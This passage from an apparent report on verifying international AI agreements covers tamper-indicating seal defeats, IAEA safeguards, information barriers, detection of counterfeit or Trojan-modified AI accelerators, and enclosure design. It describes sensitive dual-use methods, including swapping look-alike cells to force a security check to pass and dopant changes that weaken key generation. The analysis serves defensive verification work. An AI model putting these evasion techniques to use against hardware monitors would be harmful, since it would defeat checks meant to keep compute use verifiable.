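A seal also needs an identity that is hard to copy. Otherwise, as Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, an attacker could replace the seal with a duplicate.

### How Los Alamos defeated 244 seals

Johnston, Anthony Garcia and Kevin Grace published the team's first large set of results in 1995. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 seals it tested. None of these seals needed electricity, and some were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 seals, including three electronic ones, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. The team had tested 198 seals by 2002 and 244 by 2006, and it defeated all of them. The same team did all this work, so the later studies do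 not independently confirm the earlier ones.

For each seal, the team devised at least one attack and practised it. It then timed one person working alone with cheap tools and supplies that the public can buy, or parts that an ordinary machine shop can make. The 132 attacks on the 94 seals took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes, and the most expensive cost $750. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each of the 244 seals:

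| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The average for all attacks on the 94 seals was longer, at 4.3 minutes, but that figure includes the slower attacks on each seal.

Expensive seals took little more time to defeat than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but the correlation between price and defeat time was only 0.10, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds to the defeat time on average. A few very expensive seals can distort a straight-line fit over such a wide range, but the correlation between a seal's level of technology and its defeat time was also weak, at 0.19.

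Over half of the 244 designs were used in critical applications, and about 46 (19%) had a role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston writes that defeating even the nuclear seals did not require high-tech attacks. He does not name those seals or give separate defeat times for them in either of his 2006 accounts, so the accounts do not show how long any particular seal used by international inspectors would last.

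The sample also contained few devices like the enclosures proposed for accelerators. Of the 94 seals, 28 were adhesive tapes and only two were secure containers. The results are therefore better evidence about adhesive labels on a server's lid than about a mesh that surrounds its circuits.

### Who was fooled

The team counted an attack as successful if it reliably fooled the inspection procedure in actual use. But the team proved this in rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors for only 7% of its 393 attacks (about 28). Informal tests supported another 7%. For 52%, the users accepted after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no user to test against and relied on its own judgement.

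The team also had no standard inspection that its attacks had to pass. Many organisations had vague or inconsistent rules for using their seals. If a seal had no known user, the team followed the manufacturer's recommendations, and if there were none, it invented a procedure it considered typical. Some of these defeats were therefore due as much to careless inspection as to the seal itself.

Johnston and Garcia tried to separate the two by grading defeats according to how close an examination they survived. Defeats in the lowest grade fool an inspector who follows the usual procedure. Those in successively higher grades survive an unusually careful look at the outside, then an examination of the opened seal, and finally the best available forensic methods. The team put about 15% of 289 attacks in the top grade because it could not think of any technique that would reveal them. For the rest,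 it knew of some examination that should work. A treaty inspectorate could examine seals more closely than a shipping company could, though not necessarily every seal.

The times are for a well-practised attacker, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. The figures are therefore less relevant to an opportunistic thief, but a Prover could easily train a technician. The team limited itself mostly to simple methods, whereas a state could use more sophisticated ones. The tests may also have overstated how well inspectors usually perform, because organisations often sent their best people, who knew that somebody was trying to fool them.

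Stricter inspection leads to more false alarms, such as when an inspector treats every odd scratch as tampering. Johnston and Garcia note that for most applications a false accusation is about as undesirable as a missed attack. A false accusation between rival states could end their agreement.

Johnston judged that 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people install and inspect the seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% had feasible but more difficult ones. He wanted inspectors to train on samples of attacked seals so they would know what to look for. Yet Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco report in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) that users almost never make such changes. Security managers often asked the team whether a simple fix existed, relaxed when they heard that it did, and then never applied it.

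### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston's team thought conventional seals had a basic design flaw. Such a seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. The team instead proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret that shows nobody has tampered yet and erase it when a sensor detects an intrusion. To hide the intrusion, the attacker then has to recreate the erased secret.

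In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues describe the Time Trap, a prototype with $8 of parts. It sits inside the container and uses a secret key to calculate a new two-letter code every minute. When its light sensor detects that someone has opened the container, it erases the key within microseconds, then permanently displays the time and the code for that minute. An inspector who opens the container compares this code with the one calculated from the inspectorate's copy of the key. An intruder who opened it earlier can reset the clock or replace the device with a replica, but does not know which code should appear at the later inspection. With 13 possible letters in each position, a guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right.

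Headquarters can also use the seal to detect inspectors who skip the check. If it doesn't disclose the correct code in advance, an inspector has to open the container and look inside to report the right one.

An HSM that erases its keys works on the same principle and has the same weaknesses, including the difficulty of telling a dead battery from tampering. The Time Trap also keeps its key in an ordinary microcontroller, so a state might read the key with the laboratory methods described earlier and program a perfect counterfeit. The team had built more than 20 anti-evidence prototypes by 2006, but the claim that they are much more secure comes from the team itself.

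### What international inspectors use

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022). Over 17,000 of these were passive seals, which need no power.

The table draws on that publication and the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. More recent changes come from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

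| Seal | What makes each one unique | How inspectors check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal on a wire loop | Random scratches and solder smears inside the cap | Cut it off and compare it with photographs in Vienna | In use since the 1960s; the IAEA is gradually replacing it |
| COBRA fibre-optic seal | The random pattern of fibre ends, plus reflective particles in the body | Photograph it on site and compare | In the 2011 handbook |
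| Ultrasonic bolt for underwater use | A random arrangement of metal discs | Send sound pulses through it and compare the echoes | In the 2011 handbook |
| Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) | Secret keys | Read its log of openings with a dedicated reader | A newer electronic seal had begun to replace it by mid-2025, at eight facilities in four states |
| Field verifiable passive seal | Patterns etched into its surfaces | Photograph it on site and compare with three reference photographs | The IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 |

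The metal seal's main drawback is delay, because the inspector has to take it back to headquarters before anyone can confirm it is genuine. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that the longer a design stays in use, the more time an attacker has to find and exploit a weakness, and the metal seal has been in service for over 45 years.

The EOSS is effectively a small HSM attached to a loop of optical fibre. It sends a pulse of light round the loop about eight times a second and records every opening. A foil of fine wires lines the housing to detect drilling. If someone opens the housing, the seal deletes its keys, using a reserve battery that lasts about ten years. According to the 2011 handbook, nobody knows how to splice the fibre in the gap between two pulses. Even if that is still true, an attacker could cut through the container wall instead. Inspectors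 therefore have to examine the container as well as the seal, and the IAEA has a laser system that maps a container's surface.

White and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, tried to make tampering easier to see with the Puck seal, which contains coloured beads that turn black if air gets in. Of 83 assembled for testing, one darkened immediately and four more darkened when the team inserted the wire. Pucks with wire entry points also darkened over three to four months at room temperature, enough for an inspector to suspect tampering, and within days at 55 °C. The seals would need considerable improvement to work in the warm air behind a rack of accelerators.

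### Seals among other checks

Los Alamos National Laboratory's press release *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) points out that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed. IAEA inspectors rely mainly on accounting, comparing a state's records of its nuclear material with their own counts and measurements. They use seals and cameras to avoid repeating every measurement at every visit, and if a seal is broken, they can measure the material again.

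Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a likely diversion route with two devices that an attacker cannot defeat in the same way, such as a seal and a camera. The interval between pictures is shorter than the time needed to remove a cask, so at least two images should show the movement. The IAEA has over 1,400 cameras, and many of its systems send data to Vienna between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work, and they sometimes visit at short notice, which gives the operator less time to repair a seal or remove equipment.

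Safeguards inspections take a lot of people. In 2021, about 280 inspectors spent more than 14,600 days in the field, covering over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The IAEA's experience shows that a seal programme can run for decades in many countries, but it can't show how often states have defeated the seals, because a successful attack would go undetected. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025, but this figure measures how rarely the equipment broke down rather than how well it resists attack.

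Seals also depend on the state letting inspectors return, which a better seal cannot ensure. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that Iran still allowed access to facilities unaffected by the June 2025 attacks, but had withheld other reports and access that its safeguards agreement required.

### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Some treaty measurements require a device that processes one side's secrets and reports a result to the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. Confirming that an object is a genuine warhead is harder, because a detailed measurement could reveal the weapon's design.

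Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed verifying warheads with information barriers, devices that measure a warhead's radiation, analyse the data internally and show only whether the object passed. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the state that owns the warhead must be sure the device leaks nothing, while the inspectors must be sure it contains no hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. The same conflict would arise with a monitor in an AI accelerator, where the secrets would be model weights and training data instead of weapon designs.

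The most ambitious attempt to put such devices into service was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA pursued from 1996 to 2002. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that it was meant to let the IAEA verify classified forms of material from weapons. The participants drafted a model agreement and a technical framework, and US researchers built a prototype that measured six properties and used five computers. After elections changed the leadership in both countries, the new administrations decided, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". The system never went into use, though Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the model agreement could still be the basis for a new one.

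Joint technical work continued for a time. In *Trusted Processor*, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) describe how Russian weapons scientists evaluated a processor that Sandia had developed for information barriers, then began designing their own. Britain and Norway started another joint project in 2007 and published its circuit diagrams and software. But Kütt and Glaser conclude that nobody has demonstrated a system that would satisfy both sides, despite 30 years of research. The inspectors may want to take the device apart after the measurement, but that is when the owner has the most reason to keep it, because it has just processed secret data.

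Random selection can ease this problem. If the owner supplies 20 identical devices and the inspectors choose which to use and which to take home and dismantle, the owner cannot know which ones to rig. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged device, which is much harder with a modern processor than with a simple circuit.

Inspectors can also obtain a genuine warhead for comparison by randomly selecting one from a deployed missile. A state is unlikely to put fakes on its missiles, because that would weaken its arsenal. The same reasoning does not work well for accelerators, because a Prover loses little by filling its racks with modified chips that still compute normally.

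Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor is too old for anyone to have sabotaged it for this purpose. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Hobbyists have photographed its die and reconstructed the entire circuit, so inspectors could compare a sample with a public reference. The designs are open source and cost about $250, according to Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

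The device counts gamma rays in twelve energy bands and compares each count, *M*ᵢ, with the count from a reference warhead, *T*ᵢ:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

A large total indicates a different object. If the reference count in one band is 10,000, a measurement of 10,100 adds 1 to the total and a measurement of 10,300 adds 9. The parties would have to negotiate the highest acceptable total because genuine warheads of the same type vary in age and manufacture. In tests with small radioactive sources in place of warheads, the device detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

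The reference measurement is secret, so in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) proposed storing it on punched cards. Glaser later added masks that let the parties reveal some features of the cards and hide the rest.

The argument from age applies only to parts that are old. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so inspectors would have to rule out a modern copy with extra circuits. The prototype also depends on newer components, including the chip that converts the detector's signal into numbers. A processor that handles a few thousand gamma rays a second is too slow to monitor an accelerator's calculations, although it might be fast enough to check a seal or read a simple counter.

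### An accelerator is not a cask

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with certain preparations, including a secure and affordable way for inspectors to check the hardware, verifying an AI agreement need not be harder than what states have managed in nuclear arms control. This comparison is more encouraging about inspection as an institution than about seals.

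Spent fuel is only stored in its cask, so an inspector who finds the seal and walls intact knows that the fuel is still inside and has not been used. An accelerator keeps working while sealed, and it can serve a permitted chatbot one week and train a forbidden model the next. An intact seal can show that nobody altered the hardware, but something inside the enclosure still has to monitor the work and report on it. Power, coolant and data also have to cross the sealed boundary, and the Prover can attack through the data connection without opening the enclosure.

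Accounting is also a weaker backup for seals on accelerators than for seals on nuclear material. Diverted plutonium leaves a shortage that inspectors can measure, but an accelerator used for forbidden training is still in its rack afterwards. Inspectors can remeasure the contents of a cask if its seal fails, whereas for an accelerator they have to establish whether anyone has altered a chip with billions of transistors.

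Data centres would need many seals, and technicians would often have to break them to make repairs. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators, with four to a tray and one seal on each tray, would need 25,000 seals, close to the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. Judging by the interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run, a fleet of this size could also need frequent repairs, each with an inspector present or a trusted record of the work. Sealing whole racks of 72 accelerators would reduce the number of seals to about 1,400, but technicians would then have to break the seal on a whole rack to repair one accelerator.

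The IAEA has sealed devices that keep computing inside facilities it does not control. Its cameras process and sign their own images, with the sensor and critical electronics in a tamper-indicating core. But the IAEA chooses the cameras and their software, and they do one fixed job, whereas an accelerator belongs to the Prover and has to run the Prover's programs. A separate monitoring module that inspectors supplied and owned would be more like one of these cameras, though it would still depend on the accelerator for accurate information.

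## Detecting counterfeit and covertly modified accelerators

Inspectors have to establish what a device is before they seal it, because a seal can be intact around an accelerator that was never the one the Prover declared. How hard this is depends on whether someone has relabelled a chip, copied another chip's identity, altered the circuit during manufacture or added parts to a genuine board.

### False labels, copied identities and hidden changes

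A relabelled chip is a genuine product passed off as a different one. A Prover would gain more by declaring a powerful accelerator as a weaker model that the agreement exempts than by making a cheap chip look expensive, as fraudsters do. It could also move working accelerators elsewhere and fill their rack with dead boards. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarises records from five US prosecutions, whose still unproven allegations involve relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Attestation should expose a false label, because the certificates identify the chip. A speed test works less well, since a powerful chip can be slowed deliberately.

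A lookalike is a different device in a familiar housing. Most known examples are crude. Nasir (2026), in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, describes a graphics card with a plastic die, no working memory and a production date of 2030. An experienced hardware dealer bought it, according to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026). Such a card fails as soon as it is switched on, but a lookalike that holds a key extracted from a genuine accelerator would answer an attestation request correctly.

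Counterfeiters have also beaten authenticity checks without a stolen key. In 2020 the security company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco network switches after a software update stopped them working and made their owner suspicious. One contained an extra circuit that bypassed the signature check by changing the start-up software as the processor loaded it. F-Secure found no backdoor and concluded that the motive was profit. A state could make a similar effort to hide a training run.

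An accelerator altered during manufacture has the right label, a genuine key and approved firmware, so attestation does not detect the change. Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity agency, noted that nobody had reported one in the wild, but few people look for them. About 98% of the microelectronic components in defence systems are ordinary commercial parts, according to a 2022 report cited in *COVERT* (2026), and buyers of such parts rarely have the design files to check them against.

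The best-documented cases of added parts involve intercepted shipments. A leaked 2010 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), published in 2014, describes staff diverting shipments of network equipment, installing implants, and repacking the boxes for delivery. In a more famous case, *Bloomberg Businessweek* alleged in 2018 that Chinese spies had planted backdoors in server motherboards used by several prominent customers. All of those customers strongly denied it, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* recounts, and no one has publicly produced an altered board. The report is therefore poor evidence that the attack happened, although such an attack is technically feasible.

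A Prover already has the boards, so it does not need to intercept them. Skilled labour is also available. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documents independent repair shops in China that salvage components from dead boards of banned accelerators and modify hardware by hand.

### Where an alteration can enter

Designers first describe an accelerator's circuits in code. Software converts this code into a list of logic gates, then into a layout that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. A foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers, and other companies may test, package and assemble the chips. The stages below follow Sisejkovic and colleagues and *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

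| Stage | What could go wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Design, including bought-in blocks | A hidden function in the code | Reviewers with the full source code |
| Layout, sometimes by an outside firm | Added or replaced gates | The designer, by comparing the layout with the code |
| Manufacture | Replaced gates or altered transistors | Someone with the layout who images finished chips |
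| Testing | Altered chips pass | A second laboratory |
| Loading of keys | Two devices receive one identity | A Verifier with a register of identities |
| Packaging | A substituted or extra die | An inspector with X-ray equipment and a reference sample |
| Board assembly and delivery | Added parts, swapped or relabelled chips | An inspector who compares boards |

Rekhi and colleagues rate the danger of a hardware Trojan at 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the company that integrates the design all conspire. The rating drops to 8 if only the manufacturer is honest, and to 6 if only the designer is. These numbers are rankings, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A designer knows which rare conditions could activate a hidden circuit without anyone noticing, while a manufacturer usually has to fit extra parts into a finished layout. Rekhi and colleagues also single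 out testing, because a corrupt tester can let every earlier alteration through.

Their model assumes that the conspirators are separate companies that have to find each other, but a Prover with its own chip industry could direct all of them. The Verifier could then rely on nobody in the right-hand column of the table except its own inspectors.

Companies in the supply chain may also not know whom they are supplying. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, which US rules barred from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC's own customer checks had missed this. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

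*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) develops a threat model covering design through manufacture and compares the available countermeasures against it. It concludes that no single technique is sufficient and recommends several overlapping ones, with the strictest checks reserved for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. In an accelerator, the strictest checks would presumably cover the security processor and any monitor.

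The US government is doing similar work for its own equipment. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that in August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips in 18 categories, with protective measures for the first of three planned levels of assurance. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page lists measures for all three levels for reprogrammable chips, but only the first for custom chips. According to the chip company Rambus, multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside the guidance's primary scope, but a modern accelerator has several dies and stacks of memory in one package.

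### Comparing a finished chip with its design

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative public test of whether inspectors can find altered circuits. It used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. A "red team" changed each chip's design file in ten random places, rather than making altered chips, and a "blue team" then had to find where each chip differed from its file.

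Chip designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation. In some places the red team added a cell where there should have been inactive filler, and in others it replaced one working cell with another. In a process that destroyed the chips, the blue team removed the silicon from the back of each one, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

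| Generation | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

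Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. They also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of which they attribute to dust or debris. The three changes they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times from under a minute to almost 31 days for a 130 nm chip 1.5 mm across, depending on the chosen magnification, resolution and how long the beam rests on each point. Faster settings give a coarser or noisier picture.

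Results from 28 nm chips are a weak guide to accelerators, which use much finer processes. Even at the 28 nm rate, one microscope would need more than three and a half years to inspect a die of about 850 mm², roughly the size of each die in a Rubin accelerator. The inspection would also produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and a person who spent one minute on each would need over 5,000 hours. Researchers have imaged 7 nm processors with synchrotron X-rays, but a sharp image alone does not show how many hidden changes an inspector would find or how many false alarms there would be.

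### Cells that look the same

After the 2023 study, it was unclear whether the misses at 28 nm were due to blurry images or to the chip itself. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said he hoped machine learning would catch the changes they had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, including Becker, re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) to find the cause of the misses.

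They concentrated on vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. To reduce noise, they combined 50 examples of each type of cell into a map of where its vias should be. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the proportion of vias that matched. If 12 of 16 vias coincide, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

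Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. But five pairs of 28 nm cells had a score of 1, as did one pair each at 90 nm and 40 nm. Many of the most similar pairs were a cell and its logical opposite, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

The new method found every change in the original test, including the three that the blue team had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. Becker's hope was justified for those changes. But an attacker would not choose cells at random, and the method missed most swaps within the five identical pairs. Sharper images would not help if the cells in a pair have the same imaged features.

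To show what such a swap could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. Replacing two cells in a 28 nm version, without changing the wiring, made a security check always pass, so every program ran with the highest privileges. They tested the swap in layout files and did not manufacture the chip.

A comparable change to an accelerator's monitor might make it report every workload as permitted, but inspectors could expose it by running a forbidden workload. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that their alteration would become obvious once a program tried to do something it should not. A stealthier version would stay dormant until it received a secret signal, but it would need many more altered cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

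Dorschel and colleagues also propose that designers avoid the indistinguishable pairs of cells, which software can identify in advance. This would have little effect on the chip's size or speed, and a treaty could require it for the monitor and security processor. The remedy would help only against an attacker who swaps cells from the foundry's standard set. They excluded a foundry that is free to change anything because, they argue, no practical defence exists against it.

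### Changes below the visible layout

A foundry can alter a transistor without moving any of its parts by changing its doping, the traces of other elements added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the doping of a few transistors could fix a gate's output at 0 or 1 while its metal wiring stayed the same.

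"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" shows how changing the doping of transistors could weaken a published Intel design for a random number generator. The altered generator's output would still look random and pass statistical tests, but an attacker who knew about the change would face, for example, only 32 bits of unpredictability instead of 128.

This would undermine attestation, because anyone who learns the secret random number used in an ECDSA signature can compute the private key, as happened in EUCLEAK. If that number had only 2^32 possible values, about 4 billion, an ordinary computer could try them all. The alteration would be a class break created at the factory, since every accelerator from that production run would have the same weakness and the Prover could recover each one's key from a single signature without opening the device.

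A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that altered doping is visible under an electron microscope. They removed the upper layers of a test chip and could distinguish all four combinations of doping. But they had to photograph the layer just above the transistors, which they estimated could take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues still consider such imaging costly and difficult to keep consistent across a whole die. It might be practical for a small random number generator whose location the inspectors know.

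### Inspection that leaves the chip working

Inspectors cannot dismantle every accelerator, so they would examine most of them with less destructive methods. SAE AS6171, an aerospace industry standard for detecting counterfeit parts, covers methods such as visual inspection, X-rays and electrical tests. An X-ray can reveal a missing die or an unexpected component on a board, and the chip normally survives. X-ray inspection should therefore catch plastic dies and carelessly added parts. But ordinary X-ray machines cannot resolve individual transistors, so the alteration to Ibex would go undetected.

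Infrared light can show more of the silicon. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang described how to photograph a chip through its back with an infrared lamp and a lightly modified digital camera. The picture is too coarse to show single transistors in a modern chip, but it shows the size and position of larger blocks. Huang wanted to rule out the presence of enough extra circuitry to fake a chip's self-test results. An inspector could use the picture to look for large additions and the self-tests to look for small changes.

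On an accelerator, someone would have to remove the cooler and refit it afterwards. Future chips with power wiring on the back would block the light. The method also can't detect a circuit that was part of the original design, because it would appear in the reference picture too.

Electrical testing fails if a hidden circuit responds only to a rare signal. If that signal is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion random numbers a second would need centuries, on average, to trigger the circuit. *COVERT* proposes a more selective test for commercial processors that provokes events inside the chip. This could find a circuit triggered by such events, but a designer who knows the method can choose a different trigger.

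### What to compare the chip with

Every comparison needs a trusted reference, such as the design file or a "golden" chip that the inspector believes to be clean. Both 28 nm studies assumed that the original design was clean and that any alteration was made later. If the designer hid a function in the original code, the finished chip would still match its design file.

States have good reason to worry that a manufacturer's own reference may be compromised. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments, as *The Washington Post* revealed in 2020. A customer who compared one of these machines with the manufacturer's reference would have found nothing wrong. China's internet regulator has already asked about possible US government backdoors in NVIDIA's chips, according to GamersNexus.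 NVIDIA denies that there are any, but China would be unlikely to accept its design files as proof.

Manufacturers are also reluctant to share those files. Even the academic study's public data set, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains only simplified versions that show each cell's outline but not its contents. An inspector needs far more detail to check how the circuit works, but an accelerator's design is among its maker's most valuable secrets.

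Several approaches try to avoid the need for a trusted manufacturer:

| Approach | Main difficulty for a treaty |
|---|---|
| Compare many chips with one another | Misses an alteration that all of them share |
| Publish the design and image the finished chips | Makers would have to give up their secrets, and attackers could study the design |
| Split manufacture between two foundries | The parties must agree on who finishes the chip |
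| Compare the design with measurements taken inside the factory | The factory could falsify the measurements |
| Have a trusted chip check the results of an untrusted one | Shows that a result is correct, but not that the untrusted chip did no other work |

Bellemare favours open hardware because current attestation rests on trust in the chip's manufacturer. A programme at IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, aimed to split production so that it could use advanced commercial foundries without giving any of them the complete design. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), describes building a three-dimensional picture of the chip from data collected during production. This would leave the chip intact and could cover every wafer, so it might suit a foundry where both sides had permanent inspectors.

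*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes the last approach. A fast, untrusted chip produces a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, and a slower chip from a trusted factory checks the proof. This catches wrong results, but a Verifier is more concerned about a chip that does permitted calculations correctly and trains a forbidden model between them, which the proofs would not reveal.

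Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification authorities and ways to share production data while preserving confidentiality. A neutral laboratory could examine a design without passing it to the rival state. Each state would still have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the laboratory, because an intelligence service that did so would obtain the design and control the verdict.

A separate monitor chip would be easier to examine than the accelerator itself. Puschner and colleagues imaged and analysed nearly 2 mm² of their 65 nm chip in 26 hours, with only six false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues found no identical pairs among that chip's cells, although bright spots in the images made some similar cells hard to distinguish. A monitor made in an older process, from a published design, could be small enough for both sides to examine completely. The accelerator would still be too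 large to examine this way, and the monitor would depend on signals from it.

### Agreeing on what a destroyed chip contained

Detailed imaging destroys the chip, so nobody can install it afterwards or repeat the examination from the beginning. Inspectors would have to sample the delivered accelerators at random and assume that the rest are similar. This works well if a foundry altered the masks, the templates it uses to print every chip in a run. A Prover could avoid detection more easily by mixing a small, separately made batch with unaltered chips. Inspectors should therefore sample chips from racks already in service as well as from the factory.

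Choosing chips at random would not by itself settle a dispute over an inspector's findings. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from an academic workshop, discusses how an inspector could prove that a chip had been altered once it has been dismantled. An inspector might invent a finding, or report no alterations without examining the chip. The chip's key no longer works by then, so it cannot confirm which device the fragments came from.

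The workshop participants suggested registering every chip before selection and including some deliberately altered ones to test the inspectors, but they did not arrive at a complete protocol. If an inspector misses an altered chip, it may be hard to tell whether the inspector was careless or the method could not detect the alteration. The manufacturer also has to produce the altered chips, which could end up in real machines. The participants also considered examining chips in public, much as officials recount disputed votes.

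Under an AI agreement, both states could send specialists to the same laboratory. They would request an attestation report from the selected accelerator, mark its die in a way that survives preparation for imaging, and watch each other throughout the imaging. Each side would keep a copy of the raw images. This procedure would make it harder to invent a finding or deny a real one, but it would also give the Verifier's specialists a detailed view of the Prover's chip.

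## Engineering studies of enclosures for AI accelerators

Once inspectors accept an accelerator as genuine, its enclosure has to protect it from tampering until their next visit. Hardware security modules (HSMs) have the strongest enclosures on the market, but engineers cannot simply build a larger one for an accelerator, which gives off much more heat than the processor in an HSM, exchanges much more data with its neighbours, and sits in a machine that technicians have to repair.

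### Heat

NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat from an area of silicon roughly the size of a matchbox. Petrie and Aarne consider placing the enclosure wall either between the chip and its cooler or around both.

A wall beneath the cooler has to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across a layer is

Δ*T* = *Pt* / (*kA*)

where *P* is the heat flowing through it, *t* its thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Suppose 1,200 watts pass through 1,700 mm². A plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would need a difference of about 350 °C, and the chip would fail long before that. Silicon of the same thickness would add only about half a degree. The printed plastic envelopes around HSMs are therefore useless in this position, and designers would have to build the sensing tracks into a material that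 conducts heat far better.

A wall around the cooler can be made of ordinary materials, but it needs openings. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe enters from outside. With a closed loop, however, someone would have to open the enclosure to fix a leak or a failed pump inside.

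Petrie and Aarne suggest these options but report no tests of them. The radio option looks the least certain, because a single fan disrupted the detector that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested in a desktop computer.

### Data and power

An H100 accelerator exchanges about 3 terabytes of data a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with other accelerators over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the machine. An attacker can tap or alter any link that crosses the enclosure wall, so the chip has to encrypt the data on it.

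Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by assuming 75 operations for each byte and comparing the total with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. For NVLink, this gives

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

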